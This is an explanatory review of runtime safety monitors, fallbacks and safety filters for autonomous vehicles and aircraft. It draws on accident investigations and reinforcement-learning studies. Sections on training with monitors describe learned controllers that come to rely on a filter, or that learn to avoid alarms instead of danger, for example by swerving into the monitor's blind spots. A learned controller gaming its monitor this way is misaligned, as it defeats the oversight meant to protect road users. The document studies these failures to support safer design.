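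In their review, Ferreira and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. Checks written with expert knowledge of the task can be effective, but they seem to raise more false alarms and need a new design for each application. Comparing predictions with data from a second sensor works well for locating objects, but lidar data cannot show whether a network has read a traffic sign correctly. Researchers choose their own datasets and measures, which makes published results hard to compare, so Ferreira and colleagues call for a common benchmark that includes complete autonomous systems.

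### From a withheld answer to a stopped vehicle

A tally of errors and omissions treats all wrong answers alike. In a car, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing, while missing a pedestrian can be fatal. The three measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed, described at the start, capture this difference because they score what happens to the whole system. They also fit together in the same way as the error measures. From their definitions:

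Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety without the monitor

The right-hand side is all the harm that perception errors cause. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to this total, just as the rejected errors and the remaining errors add up to the classifier's original error. The total is fixed for a given system and set of test situations, so any increase in Safety Gain reduces Residual Hazard by the same amount. In their test with a pedestrian, the monitor prevented half the accidents. If perfect perception would have prevented all the accidents, Safety Gain and Residual Hazard were equal.

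Availability Cost depends not only on the share of outputs rejected but also on how the vehicle reacts to a rejected output and whether rejections come singly or in long runs. In the same test, the car lost most of its driving time to a few wrongly rejected images, because a single alarm stopped it permanently.

Suppose a car gets 20 images of each traffic sign as it approaches, and its checker rejects a quarter of all images. If the rejections were independent, the chance of losing all 20 images of a sign would be about one in a trillion, and the rejections would hardly matter. But the images show the same sign in the same light, so if the checker rejects one, it will probably reject the next. In the worst case, the car loses every image of a quarter of the signs. The rejection rate is 25 percent in both cases, so a test on separate images cannot distinguish a harmless checker from one that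 makes the car unusable.

Khokhar and colleagues consider occasional omissions acceptable for traffic signs and lights, as long as a correct answer arrives early enough for the car to react. For pedestrians, they expect an omission to trigger emergency braking. A designer could reduce false stops by waiting for several omissions in a row, but the wait would use up stopping distance, as would a higher alarm threshold.

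Trains can cope with omissions more easily than aircraft. Railway components exchange messages in regular cycles, and when one sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and can bring the equipment to a safe stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop safely, so its designers need to give it a way to continue without the missing answer.

A car on a motorway is more like the aircraft than the train. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be unsafe there and that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. The car could instead switch to a simpler controller that does not need the rejected answer, but such a controller is hard to design when only a learned network can interpret the camera images. Ferreira and colleagues consider this problem important and neglected, since most studies of perception monitors do not investigate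 what the vehicle should do after the alarm.

Sometimes the system can replace the answer instead of stopping. It can switch to a backup sensor, look again at higher resolution, or give a less specific answer. For example, Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a classifier that cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck" could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the controller to keep a safe distance.

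## Interventions that failed or did harm on roads and in aircraft

People have been injured and killed because of what a vehicle did, or failed to do, after an alarm. Investigators have reconstructed some of these cases to a fraction of a second. Nancy Leveson developed a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) that helps to classify such cases. An engineer lists the commands that each component can give and works out when each would be dangerous, even if every part works as designed.

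The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. "Hazard" is broader there than in the earlier sections because it can include lost performance, so a car that blocks a junction without touching anyone can count. The handbook distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe and illustrates them with an airliner's automatic wheel brake.

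| The command is | Airliner's automatic brake | Cases on the road and in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not brake after landing | Uber, 2018 |
| Given when harmful | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Tesla, 2021; Qantas, 2008; Cruise, 2023 |
| Given too early or too late | Brakes too long after touchdown | Uber, 2018 |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Cruise, 2023; Waymo, 2025 |

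The first row is a missed failure and the second is a false alarm. A command that comes too late is also a missed failure if the accident still happens. The last row has no counterpart in the earlier table of four outcomes, because that table covers one moment at a time and so cannot show that a correct stop lasted too long.

Engineers can apply STPA to any component that gives commands, so the cases below include controllers and fallbacks. Only some are strict examples of a separate monitor overriding a controller.

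### A delay to avoid false alarms: Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

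| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, stationary or driving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then riding along the next lane | Nothing |
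| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the SUV's path | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The radar detected the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

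Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

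If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, the software would apply the maximum braking Uber allowed. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, and it hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Without the delay, the car would still have hit her at around 50 km/h if it had stayed within Uber's braking limits, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase left too little time to reach full braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision,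 if the brakes had taken hold without delay.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had made a person the main safeguard in emergencies. The NTSB also blamed the company for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention when automation usually works.

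All of this software was part of the controller. The car also had a separate monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was engaged. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. Its brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, in part because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

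In their 2021 talk, Terrosi and colleagues cited the Tempe crash as a case where the safety brake had been disabled to prevent erratic driving. The NTSB's final report gives different reasons for switching off Volvo's brake. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for which commands to follow if both systems sent them. Uber's own software had a one-second delay because its designers feared false alarms. Tempe is therefore a case of a missing monitor and a controller designed to brake later in exchange for fewer false alarms.

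After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available during automated driving and allowed its own software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told investigators its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is right, most of the improvement came from a better controller, which would have recognised the pedestrian earlier, rather than from a better monitor.

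### False emergency braking after an update: Tesla, 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to cars in an early test programme for its driver-assistance system. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. Tesla described this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

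The update had introduced a communication fault between two chips. The fault appeared when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of the chips had been asleep. The neural networks that interpret camera video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should have. They could output negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which could trigger the emergency brake.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, the company disabled the emergency brake and the warnings, or restored an earlier version of the software. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and began sending a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had the correction when Tesla filed its report on 29 October. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but acknowledged that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a collision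 from behind.

This is a fairly strict example of a monitor that intervened when it should not have, although in many of these cars the controller it checked was a human driver. Tesla's first response amounted to judging that, for a day or so, the cars were better off with no monitor than with a faulty one. At least in Tesla's view, then, the monitor did net harm in the sense of the earlier cost comparison.

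The recall also shows that a monitor can change without anyone intending it. Terrosi and colleagues assumed a hand-written monitor that stays the same until someone rewrites it. But Tesla's emergency brake depended on neural networks and the timing of the chips that ran them, so a general software update changed its false alarm rate.

A longer dispute about Tesla's braking concerned the controller. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints of what drivers called "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes the fault as separate from the emergency brake. The fault occurred only while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged.

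Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour was consistent with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. It identified no collisions among the 695,000 cars covered, but said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

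Braking for a shadow feels much the same to a passenger whether the controller or the monitor causes it, but the remedy is different. Removing the emergency brake would not have stopped phantom braking, and anyone who counts these complaints as false alarms by a monitor will blame the wrong component.

### A protection that acted on false data: Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page for its final report.

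The computers' command was meant to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Three separate units measured this angle, called the angle of attack. Two worked normally throughout the flight, but the third began to send brief false values, or spikes, of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

The flight computers had a filter for such errors. The full ATSB report describes how it worked:

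1. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one unit differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
2. For control, they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle value, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. After those 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average once without comparing the three values again.

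A single short spike did no harm because it had ended by the time the computers checked again. A permanent error did no harm either, because the computers rejected the unit after one second. But if one spike ended within a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2-second period ended, the later spike passed through the filter. The computers then averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get about 26 degrees, which they treated as an approaching stall.

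Two protections then acted together. One could move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by up to 4 degrees, and the other by up to 6. The recorder showed the elevators at 10.3 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his control stick about a second after the dive began, but the elevators took another one or two seconds to respond. A second, milder dive came less than three minutes after the first.

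The computers also checked for implausible values. An angle above 30 degrees would have switched the aircraft to a mode in which the first of the two protections was unavailable, so a larger error might have led to a milder dive. But the computers averaged the false value with a correct one, which kept the result below that limit.

The designers had considered where a false command would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the first protection acted only if the high angle lasted at least two seconds, which was longer than the system could take to reject a faulty unit. The second protection was inactive at the low speeds of a landing approach. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet after a false command, even if the pilots did nothing.

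These protections functioned as monitors, since they could override the pilots to keep the aircraft within safe limits, but they were built into the controller, because the same computers flew the aircraft. Although nothing in them was learned, the case is relevant to learned systems because the protection did what its designers had specified for a stall, and only its input was wrong. Airbus later changed the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

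### Fallbacks that moved too soon or waited too long

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the fallback was to pull out of the lane. The car dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars the following month.

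The second movement did the additional harm. In STPA's terms, the command to pull over was harmful in that context, or the car released its brakes too soon. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. A monitor that checked only the road ahead would not have helped, since the danger was underneath the car. The component that acted was a fallback designed to make the car safer after something had gone wrong.

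Robotaxis have also caused trouble by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent requests faster than the staff could answer them.

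Each stop was cautious and probably harmless by itself. The harm came from many cars stopping at once and waiting a long time. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute, and 15 requests arrive every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait ten minutes for an answer. On an ordinary day, the same staff might answer every request within seconds, so tests of single cars, or of the fleet in normal conditions, would not reveal this problem.

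Here too, the component that acted was a fallback triggered by the controller's own uncertainty. So neither San Francisco case is strictly an example of a monitor wrongly overriding a controller, but any monitor that hands control to such a fallback takes on the fallback's weaknesses.

### Rear-end collisions and the accidents that braking prevents

The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. The test car itself hit something in only two.

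These figures are consistent with automated cars braking in ways that other drivers do not expect, but they do not establish it, because cars also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights. To attribute the collisions to needless braking, investigators would need to know how many followed a sudden stop and how often human-driven cars were hit from behind on the same roads.

Better evidence comes from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. In a 2017 study, Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars that had both this system and a collision warning with crashes of the same models that had neither. Equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 50 percent less often, but were hit from behind about 20 percent more often.

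If a car without the system would rear-end another vehicle as often as it is rear-ended, these percentages imply 15 percent fewer crashes of the two kinds combined. The added collisions would cancel two fifths of the benefit. False alarms don't cause all of these added collisions, because a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also be hit from behind. Buyers who choose the system may also drive differently from those who don't.

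The benefit is clear for human drivers, who often look away at the wrong moment, but the same percentages would not hold for a learned controller that rarely approaches a stopped car too fast.

Tesla's phantom braking gives a rough idea of how often needless slowing leads to a collision. The regulator counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates and identified no collisions. If we treat each report as one independent event, the 95 percent upper limit on the collision rate is about one per 8,600 events, well below the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. But these were mostly partial slowdowns, and a driver was there to press the accelerator. A driverless car that makes a full emergency stop would probably be hit more often.

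### Why incident reports cannot give rates

The Tesla investigation also shows that a count of incidents reveals little about their frequency. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the investigation, although its opening notice gave the number as 354. By 4 May 2022, the total was 758, according to a letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2022). Complaints thus more than doubled in eleven weeks, while Tesla was releasing software to reduce the problem.

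The cars had probably not become worse. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with public events such as the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and the press coverage of both. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Improved software may explain much of the fall, but owners may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the feature or seen no point in complaining again.

The number of reports also depends on who collects them. Over the whole investigation, the regulator received 1,182 reports directly, while Tesla's own records contained 25,731, about 22 times as many. Even the larger number can't be converted to a frequency without the distance that the cars drove with the feature engaged. The estimated number of cars rose during the investigation, from 416,000 to 695,000.

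Records of exposure are better in aviation. The dive of Qantas Flight 72 was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the related A340, so a rate can be calculated, but it is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one case per 5 million flight hours to one per 1.1 billion.

A rate of harmful interventions would also leave out the accidents that interventions prevented. When stall protection or an emergency brake works, there is usually no accident to report. Investigators can show in detail how an intervention did harm, but counting the accidents that the same component prevented requires a comparison like Cicchino's.

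## Training a controller with or without its monitor

A learned controller can conflict with a monitor that engineers add only after training, much as Uber's software could have given commands that conflicted with those of Volvo's emergency brake. The controller has learned how the car responds to its commands, but the monitor now overrides some of them.

### A monitor added after training

In reinforcement learning, a training episode commonly ends when the controller crashes. A controller that keeps hitting one kind of obstacle therefore gets no training in what to do after a successful emergency stop, which is the situation it is in after the monitor intervenes.

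Suppose a controller fails to recognise a lorry parked in the car's lane. It keeps the car at 50 km/h, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared whenever the car is slower. The monitor requires a gap to the lorry of at least the stopping distance plus 0.4 seconds of travel, and it checks the gap ten times a second. It brakes at 7 metres per second squared if the gap is too small and releases the brake as soon as the gap is large enough. The table shows what happens in this invented example, assuming the brakes act instantly.

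| Seconds | Speed | Gap | Required gap | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h | 18.6 m | 19.3 m | The monitor brakes |
| 0.3 | 42 km/h | 14.8 m | 14.7 m | The monitor releases the brake and the controller accelerates |
| 0.4 | 43 km/h | 13.6 m | 15.1 m | The monitor brakes |
| 1.0 | 28 km/h | 7.6 m | 7.5 m | The controller accelerates |
| 1.1 | 29 km/h | 6.9 m | 7.8 m | The monitor brakes |
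| 1.5 | 19 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.0 m | The controller accelerates |
| 1.6 | 19 km/h | 3.7 m | 4.2 m | The monitor brakes |

The monitor brakes four times in 1.6 seconds. The controller repeats the rejected action each time because its input doesn't show that the monitor has braked or why. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering". The car lurches forward until it is almost touching the lorry but does not hit it, and the traffic behind has to react to every lurch.

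A monitor that holds the brake until the car has stopped avoids the switching. But the controller then takes over at a standstill just behind a lorry it cannot recognise, a state it may never have been in during training. A false alarm can also put the controller in an unfamiliar state, for instance with the car at walking pace and halfway into the next lane.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much performance is lost when the monitor is added only after training. Their simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and earned up to one point at each of 250 time steps, depending on how close it was to the path. The monitor was a safety filter that looked 20 steps ahead and changed unsafe commands as little as possible. It kept the drone within an area 5 percent smaller than the figure, so it would repeatedly correct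 a controller that tried to follow the path exactly.

Controllers trained without the filter averaged 222 points when they flew alone and 200 with the filter. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the filter put the outer edge of the path out of reach. But the best controllers trained with the filter scored 214 with it, recovering about 60 percent of the loss. Their commands also changed less than half as abruptly.

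A simpler method, training without the filter but with a penalty for leaving the permitted area, recovered nearly half of the loss. Controllers trained this way averaged 210 points in simulation when run with the filter. On a real drone, the simpler method scored 312 points out of 375, close to the 316 for training with the filter and well above the 264 for training with neither the filter nor the penalty. The simulated averages come from five controllers per method, and scores varied by about 15 points from flight to flight, so small differences between methods mean little.

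### What the learning algorithm records

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With a monitor present, the action u that the controller proposes can differ from the action v that the car carries out. What the controller learns depends on how the record combines u and v.

| Training | Action recorded | Reward recorded | Next state recorded |
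|---|---|---|---|
| Without a monitor | u | For u | After u |
| The monitor silently replaces unsafe actions | u | For v | After v |
| The monitor replaces them and the controller pays a penalty | u | For v, minus the penalty | After v |
| The monitor's alerts become an input | u | For v | After v, including whether the monitor is raising an alert |

Suppose the controller accelerates towards the lorry and the monitor brakes. With silent replacement, the record contains the controller's command to accelerate, followed by the car slowing down. This leads the controller to learn that accelerating close to a lorry slows the car down.

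Some algorithms can also learn from actions that another controller chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that with such an algorithm, engineers can treat the filter as an expert and record its action v instead of the controller's action u. The controller learns that braking near the lorry worked, but it has no record of what would happen if it accelerated there, so it may keep trying to accelerate.

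### Silent replacement

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced "shielded learning" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield corrects all unsafe actions and no others, so the system meets its safety specification from the first step of training.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect shield, or safety filter, does not limit the controller's performance, contrary to what many researchers expected. Their proof uses the largest set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to belongs to this set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes one that was already safe.

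The filter doesn't change the behavior of a controller that proposes only safe actions, so the best possible score with the filter is at least as high as the best safe controller's. It also can't be higher, because every action carried out under the filter is safe. A controller that learns to score as high as possible under the filter therefore does as well as the best safe controller, provided the same filter stays on.

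Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot car in two tasks, each with five random seeds. In one, the car drove to a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it drove as fast as possible around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training, and its final scores were at least as high as those of controllers trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

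In a doctoral thesis, Fiorino reports a similar result for a filter based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The filter eliminated unsafe actions during training in a predictable navigation task but only reduced them in a medical control task with random variation. It did not lower the reward in either task.

The lidar brake from the earlier sections fails both conditions for a perfect filter, because it misses some hazards and brakes in some safe situations. Training with it can still be useful, because a controller that loses time to false alarms when it merges into small gaps can learn to wait for larger ones, which would make false alarms rarer. But the theorem no longer applies, and the controller may also learn to avoid safe manoeuvres.

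### Reliance on the monitor

The theorem applies to the actions the system carries out and doesn't restrict what the controller proposes. If the filter replaces two different proposals with the same action, both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor a safe proposal over an unsafe one. The controller can therefore learn to drive well with the filter but still drive terribly when the filter is removed.

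Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this by switching the filter off after training. They had subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changed a command:

penalty = α × (size of the change)²

The weight α determines how much an intervention costs the controller. The table shows average scores in the simulated figure of eight.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter | Abruptness of commands with the filter |
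|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| With the filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| With the filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| With the filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| With the filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With the smallest penalty, the drone lost about 95 percent of its score when the filter was off. With α = 10, the average score did not change, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 points, which suggests that some flights still went badly. Without the filter, all the controllers sometimes left the permitted area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not consider reliance on the filter a problem as long as it stays on. In a car, such reliance would matter if the monitor's sensor failed or if engineers replaced the monitor with one that intervened in different situations.

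A driving experiment found no such reliance. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained controllers to follow another car on a simulated motorway, using the same learning algorithm as Terrosi and colleagues, DDPG. Their "safety cages" were rules that imposed a minimum level of braking when the car got too close or was closing too fast, and the controller received a small penalty for each breach. They then tested the controllers for ten hours of driving with the cages off.

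The full-sized networks never crashed, and the one trained with cages kept a slightly larger minimum distance from the car ahead (1.69 seconds of travel instead of 1.53). Kuutti and colleagues also trained a much smaller network with deliberately poor settings. It crashed in all 120 test drives when trained without cages and in none when trained with them, because the cages kept it driving long enough to learn to follow a car.

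The tasks probably explain why the result differed from the drone's. The motorway controller received the most reward when it stayed two seconds behind the car ahead, and the cages began to brake at 1.6 seconds, so a controller that drove well rarely triggered them. The drone's path led straight to where its filter intervened. If this explanation is right, a controller is more likely to become reliant on its monitor when its task rewards it for operating close to the monitor's limits, as when a delivery car has to save every second. Kuutti and colleagues' penalty may also have helped, but they did not report road tests of a network trained with the cages and without the penalty.

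### Avoiding alarms instead of danger

Penalising interventions discourages the controller from relying on the monitor, but it directly trains the controller to avoid interventions, which is the same as avoiding danger only if the monitor is perfect. If the monitor misses some hazards, the controller can also reduce its penalties by moving into dangerous situations that the monitor does not detect.

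Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, trained a network to control the accelerator of a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. A rule-based emergency brake compared how soon each car would reach the point where their paths crossed, and stopped the turning car when it could not safely go first. The network lost 25 points for each time step the brake was active. The other four parts of the reward concerned speed, staying in lane, and comfort in two directions.

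In the three test drives shown, one passing ahead of the other car and two giving way, the controller never triggered the brake. A second controller, trained without the penalty, triggered it while giving way. The penalty seems to have worked, but a handful of drives is too few to tell how often it does.

None of the five parts of the reward counted collisions. The controller learned about the other car mainly through the brake, so if the brake had failed to detect a type of collision, the controller would have had little incentive to avoid it. This omission did no visible harm here because the brake was designed to monitor the only other vehicle. In city traffic, the same reward would leave out every hazard that the brake could not detect.

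Developers would normally penalise crashes as well. But crashes in the monitor's blind spots might be rare in training, while false alarms would be common. By the earlier base-rate calculation, nearly all alarms are false once the controller is good. Most of the penalties would then train the controller to avoid whatever triggers false alarms, such as another car's exhaust fumes.

### Alerts as an input

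Engineers could instead pass the alert to the controller as part of its input. In the lorry example, the controller could then learn to stop accelerating when the monitor issues an alert, which would end the chattering. The alert could also give the controller information that its own sensors had missed, because the monitor has a separate lidar.

But the controller could learn to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of a clear road, much as a driver may stop looking back once the car has parking sensors. If the lidar then failed without warning, the monitor would miss the obstacle and the controller would not get the alert it had learned to rely on. Sending the alert to the controller therefore makes the two parts less independent.

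Few experiments have tested this arrangement. In Aksjonov and Kyrki's system, the emergency brake affected only the reward, and the network never received the brake's signal as an input.

### Whether training on alerts lowers coverage

Terrosi and colleagues ended their 2022 paper by asking whether using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would further reduce the monitor's coverage. The answer probably depends on which signal the controller learns from.

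Suppose a controller produces 100 hazards over some distance. In 80 of them it approaches an obstacle ahead too fast, and the brake prevents the accident every time. In the other 20 it cuts in front of a car coming from behind, which the brake never detects. The table shows invented results for three kinds of further training.

| Further training | Hazards the brake handles | Hazards it never detects | Coverage | Accidents with the monitor | Accidents without it |
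|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 | 100 |
| Silent replacement, penalty for crashes | 80 | 5 | 94% | 5 | 85 |
| Penalty for alarms | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Penalty for alarms, which the controller evades by changing lanes | 20 | 25 | 44% | 25 | 45 |

With silent replacement, the brake prevents every crash into an obstacle ahead, so the controller's training includes only the crashes that the brake misses. The controller learns to avoid those, which raises the monitor's coverage. This produces the safest car as long as the monitor works, but the controller is still dangerous without it.

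A penalty for alarms has the opposite effect, because it removes the hazards that the brake already handled. This alone does not make the car less safe, as in the earlier example with three versions of a controller. But the controller may also learn to avoid alarms behind slow vehicles by swerving into the next lane, which adds hazards that the brake cannot detect.

The effect would probably be weaker with real monitors. Many missed failures are hazards that the monitor detects too late, and a late alarm still carries a penalty, so training would reduce those failures too. Developers could also combine a penalty for alarms with a much larger one for crashes, which would give the controller a reason to avoid both kinds of hazard.

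None of the experiments above directly tested Terrosi and colleagues' worry about coverage. Both Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Oh and colleagues studied filters that are meant to stop every violation, so coverage could hardly drop. Kuutti and colleagues tested their controllers only with the cages off, which shows how safe a controller is alone but not how many of its remaining hazards the cages would catch. Aksjonov and Kyrki did not measure coverage. The drone results do show the benefit Terrosi and colleagues hoped for. Violations without the filter became less frequent as α rose, so a larger penalty made the controller safer on its own.

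A test would need an imperfect monitor and, for each signal, several controllers trained from different random seeds. Replaying each crash with the monitor on, as Terrosi and colleagues did, could then measure coverage for every controller.

### Monitors learned from an older controller

So far the controller has adapted to a fixed monitor. Developers can also train the monitor on a controller's failures, but the monitor may then become outdated when the controller changes.

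In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained monitors to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one a fixed number of time steps later. The car braked when the monitor predicted a collision. The monitors worked well in simple scenarios, with very few collisions and a stable rate of alarms. In more complex scenarios, they overfitted to accidental details of the training examples and raised far too many alarms.

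The correct prediction for a situation depends on which controller is driving. Suppose the old controller usually crashed when it was 15 metres from a parked car at 40 km/h, because it braked too late. The monitor learns that this situation is dangerous. If a retrained controller brakes in time, the monitor will still raise a false alarm there on every trip. If the retrained controller now also fails in a situation that the old one handled well, the monitor will raise no alarm, because it has learned that this situation is safe.

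A new controller can lower a hand-written brake's coverage, but the brake's estimate of the stopping distance remains correct. At 40 km/h the car needs about nine metres to stop, whichever controller is driving. A learned monitor can lose coverage too, and its predictions can also stop being true. This includes the monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, which predicts the risk in one particular component's output.

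Cluitmans did not retrain the driver, so the thesis cannot show how quickly a learned monitor loses accuracy as the controller changes. Developers could retrain the monitor after every controller update, but a good controller rarely fails, which leaves few failures to train on. Adding failures from older versions would bring back examples in which the old controller crashed but the new one would not.

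## Monitor designs that limit missed failures and false alarms

In Popov and Strigini's model, retraining the controller cannot lower the coverage of a monitor that prevents the accident in every hazard. Some monitors are designed to provide such complete coverage by checking where a command could take the system, which doesn't require predicting what kind of mistake the controller will make. This causes extra interventions. The ground collision system on fighter aircraft is instead designed to keep false alarms rare, even though it will miss some failures.

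### A verified backup and a switch

Lui Sha set out the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. An unverified controller normally controls the system, and engineers build and verify a simpler backup. A switch hands control to the backup when the system is about to leave the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe.

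*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft and a secondary one based on the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

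The argument for complete coverage takes four steps:

1. The system starts in the recovery region.
2. In each decision period, the switch works out every state that the controller's command could lead to before the next decision.
3. If all those states are in the recovery region, the command goes through, and the system is still in the region at the next decision.
4. If any of them is outside, the backup takes over immediately. It starts from a state in the recovery region, so it can keep the system safe.

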